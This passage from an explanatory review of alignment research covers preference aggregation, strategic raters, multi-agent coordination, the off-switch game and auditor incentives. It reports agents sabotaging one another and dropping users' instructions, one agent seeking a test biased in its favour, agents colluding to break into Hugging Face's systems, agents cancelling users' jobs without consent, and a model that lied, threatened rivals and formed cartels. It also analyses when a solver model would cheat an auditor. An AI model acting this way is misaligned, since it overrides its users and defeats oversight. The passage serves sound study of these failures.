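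The equilibrium also changes less abruptly than the highest-scoring answer. Suppose 34% of people hold the first ranking and 33% hold each of the others. A then has a slightly higher score than B or C, so a model trained only to maximize reward would always answer A. The Nash policy answers A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. If the second group is the largest by one percentage point instead, the reward maximizer switches entirely to B, while each probability in the Nash policy changes by at most two points.

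However, the benefit to minorities is limited. Liu and colleagues proved that, without a penalty for departing from the original model, Nash learning mixes answers only when no single answer wins a majority against each of the others. If 51% of people prefer A to everything else, the policy always answers A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that aims to represent groups in proportion to their size. Mixing answers suits questions of taste or opinion better than questions of fact.

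A developer can train toward the equilibrium by having the model compete against versions of itself. As in the xy game, the players may circle the equilibrium, and averaging all past policies to correct for this would require storing many copies of a large language model. Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, in which the model competes against a blend of its current and original policies. They proved that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, though the proof does not cover neural networks.

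Later work has extended the method. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* has a model play against itself using a no-regret algorithm, which over time does nearly as well as the best fixed choice would have. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved that optimistic updates can reach the equilibrium of the original game, without the bias that the penalty introduces. Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, allowed more than two players. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applied the game to image generators.

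### Whether Nash learning works better

In theory, Nash learning has an advantage even if the goal is to satisfy users on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and that β measures how reliably users choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average value to the average value the method achieves.

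When each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. At β = 5 the exact limit is 2.53, so even the best method may deliver only 40% of the possible value. Comparisons show which answer people prefer but reveal little about how strongly they prefer it. Nash learning achieves this limit. RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Gölz and colleagues derived these figures for worst cases, so the figures do not measure how much value is lost in ordinary training.

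The practical evidence is thinner. In the original experiment, models summarized Reddit posts and PaLM 2, a large language model, judged the summaries. The best of twelve versions of Nash learning beat the RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons, but only five versions won more than half the time. Plain self-play won 48.9%, and a model trained only against the original model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues wrote that they did not intend the comparison to show that either approach is superior, because the two used different learned models of human preferences.

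Munos, Piot and colleagues (2024) followed up with *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, on longer conversations, and found that a version of Nash-MD matched ordinary reinforcement learning in a setting with an explicit reward. This is reassuring, but preferences based on an explicit reward contain no cycles, which are what Nash learning should handle better. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested preference models on cycles that the researchers built by comparing each pair of answers on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Some models learned these cycles completely, which shows that the technique works when cycles exist.

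The October 2026 review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* repeats the 59.8% figure and lists the harder optimization problem as the method's drawback. Procaccia (2026) concludes that RLHF gives poor guarantees by the standards of social choice and that it is still unclear what should replace it.

### Raters who exaggerate

So far, the raters have disagreed honestly, but they could also misreport their views to change the result. Suppose three people are choosing how cautious a model should be on a numerical scale, and they want 2, 5 and 8. If the developer averages their reports, honest answers produce 5. The third person can get exactly 8 by reporting 17, because (2 + 5 + 17)/3 = 8. The first person could then restore 2 by reporting −16, and soon the developer would learn little from the reports about what anyone wants. Limiting the scale to between 0 and 10 reduces the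 damage, but the third person can still move the average from 5 to 5.67 by reporting 10.

The median removes the incentive to misreport. It stays at 5 whether the third person reports 8 or 17, and that person can change it only by reporting less than 5, which moves the median further from 8.

Raters can also exaggerate when they compare answers. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A has an average win rate of 80% and B has 70%, so A wins. If the two raters who prefer B falsely rank A below C, A's average falls to 60% and B wins, even though a majority still prefers A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda rule used here, such as rules that always pick an answer if a majority prefers it to each of the others.

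No voting rule removes the problem completely. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order, the only deterministic rule under which honesty is always best is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins. The theorem does not say that lying usually pays, or that voters know enough about one another to lie successfully. It also leaves three ways out:

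- **Payments.** A mechanism such as Vickrey-Clarke-Groves charges people for the effect of their reports on others. This works if they can express what an outcome is worth to them in money.
- **Restricted preferences.** The median works because each person wants the result to be as close as possible to a single preferred value. It could fail for someone who would accept 2 or 8 but hates 5.
- **Randomness.** If the developer picks one rater at random and follows that rater's wishes, nobody gains by lying. But in the example, the result is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 8, although 5 is the natural compromise.

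### What honesty costs

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) worked out what these limits mean for training. They assumed that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In one of their examples, with feature names added here for clarity, one rater cares only about information and the other only about humour. Answer A scores ½ on both features, and answer B scores ¾ on information and 0 on humour.

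If both raters are honest, A has a total value of ½ + ½ = 1 and B has ¾, so the developer trains the model to give A. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike humour as much as they like information, their reported value for A falls to ½ − ½ = 0. A's total is then ½, so B wins. The liar's true payoff rises from ½ to ¾, while the other rater's falls from ½ to 0. With more raters, a single liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under at least one existing method.

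Removing every incentive to misreport can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to prove that, in the worst case, any method that makes honesty optimal for all k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. With ten raters, such a method may have to follow one rater even when the other nine get nothing from that rater's favourite answer.

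They therefore proposed a method that makes honesty nearly optimal for raters. It estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. With enough raters and enough comparisons from each, the chosen policy approaches the best one.

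This guarantee holds only if the developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding humour without removing information. The choice between A and B above did not allow that. A median can also fail to reflect strong feelings. If three raters give humour weights of 0, 0 and 9, the average is 3 but the median is 0. The paper's main results are theorems, so we do not yet know how the method performs on a large language model.

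### Charging groups for their influence

Payments suit a few organizations that share a model better than they suit thousands of hired raters. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several hospitals, or departments of a company, that pay a provider to fine-tune one model for all of them. Each group reports its size and submits a reward model. The provider maximizes the groups' total value, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by understating how much it values the answers it likes least.

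The remedy adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment by counting the penalty in the others' total, which makes honest reporting a dominant strategy again. If errors in a reward model never exceed ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting it.

The researchers tested this with Llama 2 7B. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. They simulated a group that exaggerated its size, and one that exaggerated its differences from the other group. For example, a group that valued an answer at 0.6 when the other group valued it at 0.2 might report 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1. Each lie produced a model that the lying group liked better, but the extra payment outweighed the gain in every case.

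Calculating the payments exactly requires one extra training run for each group, to find out how well the others would have done without it. A provider can save money by using earlier versions of the model from the main run instead, but honesty is then no longer guaranteed to be a group's best strategy. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, though the provider may end up paying some groups. The method also requires a goal that adds up the groups' values, so it does not work for a provider that wants to help the worst-off group as much as possible.

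Other researchers have applied payments to individual raters. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes charges that make reporting honest opinions a dominant strategy, and suggests that a public agency could impose them through taxes. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates each person's values from comparisons and shows that people can gain less by lying as the estimates improve. Charging raters is hard to imagine in ordinary data collection, where companies pay them.

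### Paying for effort

A hired rater may not care how the model turns out and may simply want to finish quickly. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan presented a principal-agent model in which raters choose how hard to work and whether to report what they found. They defined three properties that a payment scheme should have, concerning uninformed reporting, honesty and effort. They also proposed a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but wrote only that they "hope to prove" it has all three.

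*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) develops a simple scheme, related to peer prediction, that pays raters according to how often their comparisons match those of their peers. Raters earn more by answering honestly if each rater's true choice is more likely than not to match a peer's. That condition fails for a rater who knows their view is unusual. Someone who prefers A when 70% of peers prefer B will match 30% of the time by being honest and 70% by lying. Paying for agreement can therefore hide the disagreements that social choice methods are meant to account for.

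### Whether raters really misreport

There is good evidence that raters' reports are unreliable, but it does not establish that raters lie to steer models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found in two sets of ratings that inconsistent answers were biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) draws on experiments in which researchers secretly swapped the face a person had chosen for another. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave confident reasons for choices they had not made. They were not acting strategically, and a mechanism that rewards honesty cannot recover a preference that a rater does not have.

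Hired raters may also have little reason to push their own views. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI tended to reject applicants for its InstructGPT project, an early use of RLHF, if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The researchers wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences". A rater in that position does better by guessing what the employer wants than by trying to change the model.

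The incentive to manipulate is stronger for people who will use the model or be affected by it, such as the hospitals in Sun and colleagues' example or members of a political movement. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* says only that such participants "may have incentives" to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues assumed strategic raters to prove their theorems, and Sun and colleagues wrote the false reports themselves. Their work shows that lying can benefit the liar, but how often real raters or groups lie remains an open question.

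As developers collect more feedback from anonymous users, whom they cannot screen or train, they may need a way to handle careless or dishonest feedback. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the stronger one. This can catch careless users, but someone who gives honest feedback on most subjects and lies about one political issue would probably go undetected.

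## Groups of agents: conflict, shared resources and responsibility, from 2024

Developers mostly train and test a model by itself or with one user at a time, treating good behaviour as a property of the individual model. This leaves open whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together.

### Control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formally models situations in which each principal leaves every decision to one agent. In these delegation games, the agents play a game with one another, and the outcome determines payoffs for both the agents and the principals. The principals' payoffs may differ from the agents'.

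In one example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or the beach road. A car's payoff is 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road.

| | Other takes motorway | Other takes beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway is the dominant strategy, so both cars take it and get an average payoff of 3. This is a failure of cooperation, because they would have averaged 4 by taking different roads. A failure of control occurs when a car takes the motorway even though its passenger wanted the sea view.

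Either failure can come from the agents' aims or from their abilities, so Sourbut and colleagues defined four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's payoffs match its principal's, once both are on the same scale.
- **Individual capability** is how close an agent comes to its best reply to the others.
- **Collective alignment** is how closely the agents' payoffs match the group's total.
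- **Collective capability** is how much of the welfare lost to selfish play the agents manage to recover. If the two cars split up half the time, they average 3.5, halfway from 3 to 4, and score 0.5.

Any one of these four can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so perfecting one doesn't guarantee the rest. Principals can lose almost all the available welfare even with perfect control of their agents. For example, a prisoner's dilemma might pay 100 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 101 to a lone defector and −1 to a lone cooperator. Two rational agents that share their principals' aims exactly will both defect, and their principals will get 0 each instead of 100.

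The main theorem gives an upper bound on the welfare the principals lose. The bound is the sum of terms for misaligned aims, the agents' mistakes, and failed cooperation, with the last term proportional to one minus collective capability. Another term is added when the agents' payoffs give the principals different weights. If one agent's payoffs are ten times as large as another's, agents that maximise the sum of their payoffs will favour the first agent's principal, even though each agent is perfectly loyal.

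### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but people wanted them to compete, as when pricing agents form a cartel.

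Agents can fail to coordinate even when each is doing the right thing. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the extra training.

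Talking does not always help agents with a common goal. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two people to hire. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were split among them. After a discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. When groups chose wrongly, agents either did not share their private facts or gave way to the apparent consensus.

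### Managing a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of conflict over a shared resource, a classic social dilemma. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

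GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models tested, keeping the resource going for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Most of the others never did, and for many the resource collapsed in the first month. When agents could talk, overuse fell by 21%. When a newcomer who cared only about its own profit joined after three months, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%. Piatti and colleagues traced many failures to agents that did not work out the later effects of a large catch, and survival improved when they told agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

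In a follow-up, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the agents wrote their own laws as short programs and voted on them. Each of the five agents needed 7 tons of fish a month to survive. With a full lake, law-making raised the share of runs in which the fishery lasted and nobody starved from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

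Laws did not help once the lake could yield only 28 tons a month, which is enough for four agents. Only 2.5% of these groups avoided starvation. The agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely agreed to it. Across all conditions, only 1.6% of proposals became law when the preview named the member to be expelled. Rehm then put one such law to many votes under different descriptions. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the member and 55% when the removal would happen later. A reserve of 100 tons, which agents could share out by law, raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly without any expulsions. A designer may therefore help a group more by giving it a reserve than by improving its voting rules.

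More advanced models are not always better at sustaining a shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested groups of models in a common-pool game with one powerful player. GPT-4o groups lasted all twelve rounds, while o3 groups lasted 7.2 rounds on average and GPT-5 groups lasted 3.8. The newer models tended to assume the worst of the powerful player, which gave them a reason to take as much as they could immediately.

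### One agent each or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different person, with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios in which the people all needed the same resource. This situation is more ordinary than that of the fishing agents, which mostly play against copies of themselves for points. The table shows results for two Claude models when team members could exchange messages.

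| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, a group placed a joint food order or booking, and one person had a particular request. Coordinators met that request about twice as often as teams did.

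Some of this gap arises because information is divided among the agents, while the coordinator receives every request itself. Outright selfishness explains little of the rest. In the budget scenarios, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the group orders, the request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before the message arrived. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but still booked a later day, because an earlier slot meant moving someone else.

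GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because replacing a job with a more valuable one raises the group's total welfare. The user whose job was cancelled may not consider this a gain, so total welfare is an incomplete measure of how well such a team works.

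Which remedy worked depended on the cause of the failure. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size in the budget scenarios, where no agent had taken charge of priorities. Letting only a leader check out did not improve group orders, because the leader could miss a message too. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs kept the request, compared with 45.5% in reruns without the block. At the clinic, firmer instructions about same-day booking raised the Opus 5 team's result to 95.3%, higher than the coordinator's result without those instructions.

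### Identical agents, identical choices

Two copies of a model with the same instructions often make the same choice in situations where two people would often choose differently. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their piece of a project the same name. The duplicate names were harmless, but the same tendency can exhaust a shared resource.

Anthropic also had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Many of those requests were presumably repeats for the same job, so the ratio exaggerates how much work went undone. The agents still faced a social dilemma, since requesting more often helps an agent only if the others don't do the same.

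A smaller experiment isolates the effect of agents being alike. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, agents chose between two servers. At the final step nine jobs remained, and the larger server had room for six jobs and the smaller one for two. In 24 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents had just learned that the larger server was working again after a failure, and were also given an explanation of how it could recover. All nine agents chose the larger server in every one of these runs, so six jobs got through and the smaller server went unused.

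This was not an equilibrium, because each agent had a 6 in 9 chance of a place at the crowded server and would have been certain of one at the empty server. Sending seven agents to the larger server and two to the smaller one would have completed eight jobs, and nobody could then have gained by switching. But agents with identical information have no way to settle which two should go to the smaller server. Even if each had chosen the larger server with probability 7/9, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

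Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent in a group a different number, without saying what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the agents could base different choices on their numbers, which spread out the requests and let more jobs get through. Overall, the models still chose each server about as often as before.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

The resource experiments usually allowed a compromise that would have served most users. Anthropic also tested what agents do when they cannot all carry out their instructions. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none had any indication that the others existed. Anthropic ran this four-hour test 120 times for each model.

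All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. The runs then ended in one of four ways:

- **Truce:** all three agents agreed on how to end the conflict. This happened in 98% of runs with Mythos 5.
- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

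Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. The figure for Mythos 5 is less reassuring than it seems because it measures only how runs ended. In some Mythos runs, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. More capable agents can also take forceful action sooner.

Even a truce is not always what the principals would have wanted. Many agents reached one by explaining their instructions, cleaning up and asking a person to decide. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to find the best-performing language, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. One agent looked for a test that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. In the terms of delegation games, these agents cooperated well but their users had less control, since no user had agreed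 to the contest.

### Faults that nobody fixes

Agents can also fail as a group when they share a goal and don't get in each other's way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either one agent or a team build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had eight programmers and a manager who divided up the work.

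The task required a program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average to at least $1,445. The builders therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard.

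Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. The order was different on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer cannot predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or the team's results on another task.

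The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Each programmer worked on its own part, so teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When an agent did notice that the program was missing sick patients, it was more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The agents had nothing to gain by this and were following their assignments closely, as people usually want agents to do.

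On average across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 4 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours explain about 84% of the original gap. Most of the drop came when the researchers added repair attempts to the analysis, which suggests that not trying to fix harm mattered more than not checking for it. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the percentage implies, because the model that labelled the behaviours from the records had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

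The remedies had very uneven results:

| Change to the team | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, with or without a focus on safety | No reliable improvement |
| Every programmer is told to take responsibility for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Programmers must report concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
| Group chat | Partial improvement for two models on the sepsis task |
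| Manager writes a document setting out safety requirements | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change any part | Larger improvement, but uneven across models |
| Safety lead and document together | Close to a single agent in almost every case |

Giving one agent both the duty and the authority to act largely solved the problem, while making everyone responsible made little difference. The document seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts; it did not lead them to test more. In another test, on business proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's. All the models came from one developer, so other companies' models may respond differently.

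### Whether cooperative training backfires

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated through a channel nobody had meant them to use and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some gave other agents' participation as a reason to continue.

According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), OpenAI believes its training played an important role in the incidents. Developers train agents to take tasks from another agent, and an agent rewarded for this may learn to defer to other agents in general, including ones with no authority over it. If so, the methods that teach agents to cooperate could also make collusion more likely.

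The explanation is plausible, but Anderson cites no comparison between models with and without this training. The agents that joined in were also unusual. They probably found the channel because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have encouraged a choice they were close to making anyway.

There is better evidence about the opposite approach, making agents less cooperative. When Anthropic trained Claude for business and for resisting hostile agents, the model began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in a simulated business contest. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Less cooperation is therefore no simple cure. An agent that holds firmly to its own task is harder for a group to lead astray, but the agents with incompatible coding tasks did the same and ended up fighting. Training needs to reward agents for recognising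 when a principal would approve of cooperation, which is harder to score than whether a team finished its work.

### Agents that enforce norms on one another

The effects of good training may not last if agents later change and the less helpful ones spread. Chassang (2026) asked in *Interactive Alignment* whether a population of agents could keep its members helpful to people without human supervision. In his model, some farms grow barley and others grow hops, and one of each must trade to make beer. Each farm sends part of its beer to humans and invests the rest. Farms that invest more take over more of the farms that close, so giving more beer to humans slows an agent's spread.

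Suppose generous farms give away half their beer. If they trade with everyone, selfish farms invest twice as much and soon replace them. The generous farms could refuse to trade with selfish ones, but while there are no selfish farms, a generous farm that would trade with anyone does no worse. The practice of refusing can therefore die out, and then selfish farms can spread. A stricter norm prevents this by requiring farms to also refuse trade with any farm that does not enforce the norm.

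Random changes can still undo the strict norm. Let u be the share of selfish farms. Strict farms trade only with one another and invest half of what they make, so their growth is proportional to ½(1 − u), while that of the selfish farms is proportional to u. The two are equal when u is one-third. If random changes make a third of the farms selfish, the whole population can therefore become selfish, but returning to the strict norm requires two-thirds of the farms to become strict. With rare random changes in both directions and only ten farms, the population would be generous about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

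Chassang proposes a pragmatic norm. Its followers share and enforce only when they form a large enough majority, and otherwise act like selfish farms so that they survive. Under certain conditions, the population spends at least half its time with everyone following the norm and sharing. He tested this with 100 farms run by a language model, each guided by a short written constitution that it revised after every round. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 rounds.

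| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and refuse farms that don't | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Strict norm | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Humans received little more beer under the strict norm than under the simpler rule, because the large number of refused trades reduced production. The pragmatic norm did best, but sharing still declined over time under all four constitutions, though enforcement slowed the decline in these simulations.

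The proposal also requires agents to know one another's real principles. A company can publish a constitution, but outsiders can hardly check that its agents consult it in every decision. Exclusion works only while agents need many trading partners, so a firm that made its own barley, hops and beer could ignore exclusion. The method also protects whatever norm the majority holds, so sellers could use it to maintain a cartel by refusing to deal with anyone who cut prices.

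## Incentives for agents whose aims and abilities are unknown, from 2016

The farms in Chassang's model could refuse to trade with selfish farms because each knew the others' principles. A developer knows much less about an agent it is about to release. The agent may have acquired aims in training that nobody chose, and abilities that it did not show in tests. Economists have long studied how to design contracts for workers whose wishes and skills are hidden from the employer. Since 2016, researchers have been investigating how much of that work applies to AI agents.

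### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a robot that does not know what a possible action is worth to its owner. The robot can take the action at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the owner decide whether to switch it off. The robot's payoff is the same as the owner's.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4. Acting at once earns 1 on average, and switching off earns 0. If the robot waits, an owner who knows the true value allows the action when it is worth 6 and stops it when it is worth −4, for an average of 3. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even without an explicit rule against disabling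 it.

The robot has less reason to wait if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly with probability e, waiting earns 3 − 5e, which is better than acting only when e is below 0.4. The robot also has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain. If it is 90% sure the action is worth 6, it should wait only if the owner errs less than about 7% of the time.

The main objection is that the model assumes the hardest part of the problem is already solved, because the robot wants what its owner wants and is only unsure what that is. A robot with a different aim may gain nothing from the owner's judgement and lose a great deal by being switched off. Even a robot that shares its owner's aim will stop deferring if its designers gave it the wrong list of what the owner might want and a proposed action looks good under every item on it.

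### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared a reward function, the formula that scores a machine's behaviour, to an employment contract. Neither can cover every situation. A worker who is paid for each box carried across a room will still walk around a vase, even if the contract does not mention vases. The worker knows what people expect, and a court would treat care for the employer's property as an implied term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

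In the economics of contracts, if an employer can measure only part of a job, paying generously for that part draws effort away from the rest, so weaker incentives may produce better work. The same can happen when developers train a machine on whatever is easiest to score.

The main objection is that the comparison explains the problem better than it solves it, because somebody must still build a machine that can work out the implied terms and has a reason to respect them. The parallel with pay is also imperfect because workers have wishes of their own before they sign a contract, whereas a machine's aims come partly from the rewards used to train it.

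### Why heavier penalties can mean less checking

Deterrence can work even if the agent does not share its principal's aims. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers.

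Suppose the solver gets 0 for honest work, 1 for cheating unchecked, and −f if the auditor catches it cheating. Checking lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, and catching a cheat raises it by 10. When f = 4, the payoffs are as follows, with the solver's first:

| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Solver cheats | −4, 9 | 1, 0 |
| Solver is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the solver always cheats, the auditor should check. The solver should then be honest, but then the auditor should stop checking, and the solver should cheat again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The auditor checks with a probability p that leaves the solver indifferent between cheating and honesty, so (1 − p) − pf = 0 and p = 1/(1 + f), or 20%. The solver cheats 10% of the time, which leaves the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

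If the penalty f rises from 4 to 9, checking falls to 10% and the solver still cheats 10% of the time. Researchers call this the paradox of penalties. To reduce cheating in equilibrium, the designer has to make checks less burdensome or increase the reward for catching cheating. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, heavier punishment reduced inspection, but people also responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts.

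The paradox depends on the auditor's freedom to stop checking. If a company could commit to checking 20% of answers whatever happened, any penalty above 4 would make cheating unprofitable. Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar protocol, in which a more reliable judge checks every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the judge is always right and the random share is 10%, a penalty above 9 deters cheating even if the auditor never flags anything.

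### Changing the rewards during training

Two learning models are unlikely to settle on such random mixtures and may circle instead, as the players in the xy game did. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed the rewards during training to keep the pair near a state in which the solver is honest and the auditor rarely needs to intervene. In their basic model, no fixed rewards can make that state an equilibrium while cheating remains tempting.

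Their method searches at two levels, repeating these steps 80 times:

1. A controller picks one of eight reward tables.
2. The solver, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, trains for 75 steps under that table. For each problem it either writes a program or abstains.
3. The auditor, which starts as a copy of the same model, also trains for 75 steps. It reads a program and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or abstains.
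4. The researchers score the pair on other problems, and the controller uses the score to make its next choice.

The score represents what the developer wants and is separate from the rewards. A correct program that the auditor leaves alone scores 1, a caught bug 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed bug −1. To choose a table, the controller draws a random number for each one and picks the table with the highest number. Each draw is centred on that table's recent scores, with a wider spread if the controller has seldom tried the table lately.

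The next table shows how often the solver submitted a wrong program, as a share of all its responses to problems held back from training.

| Training method | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, default table | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

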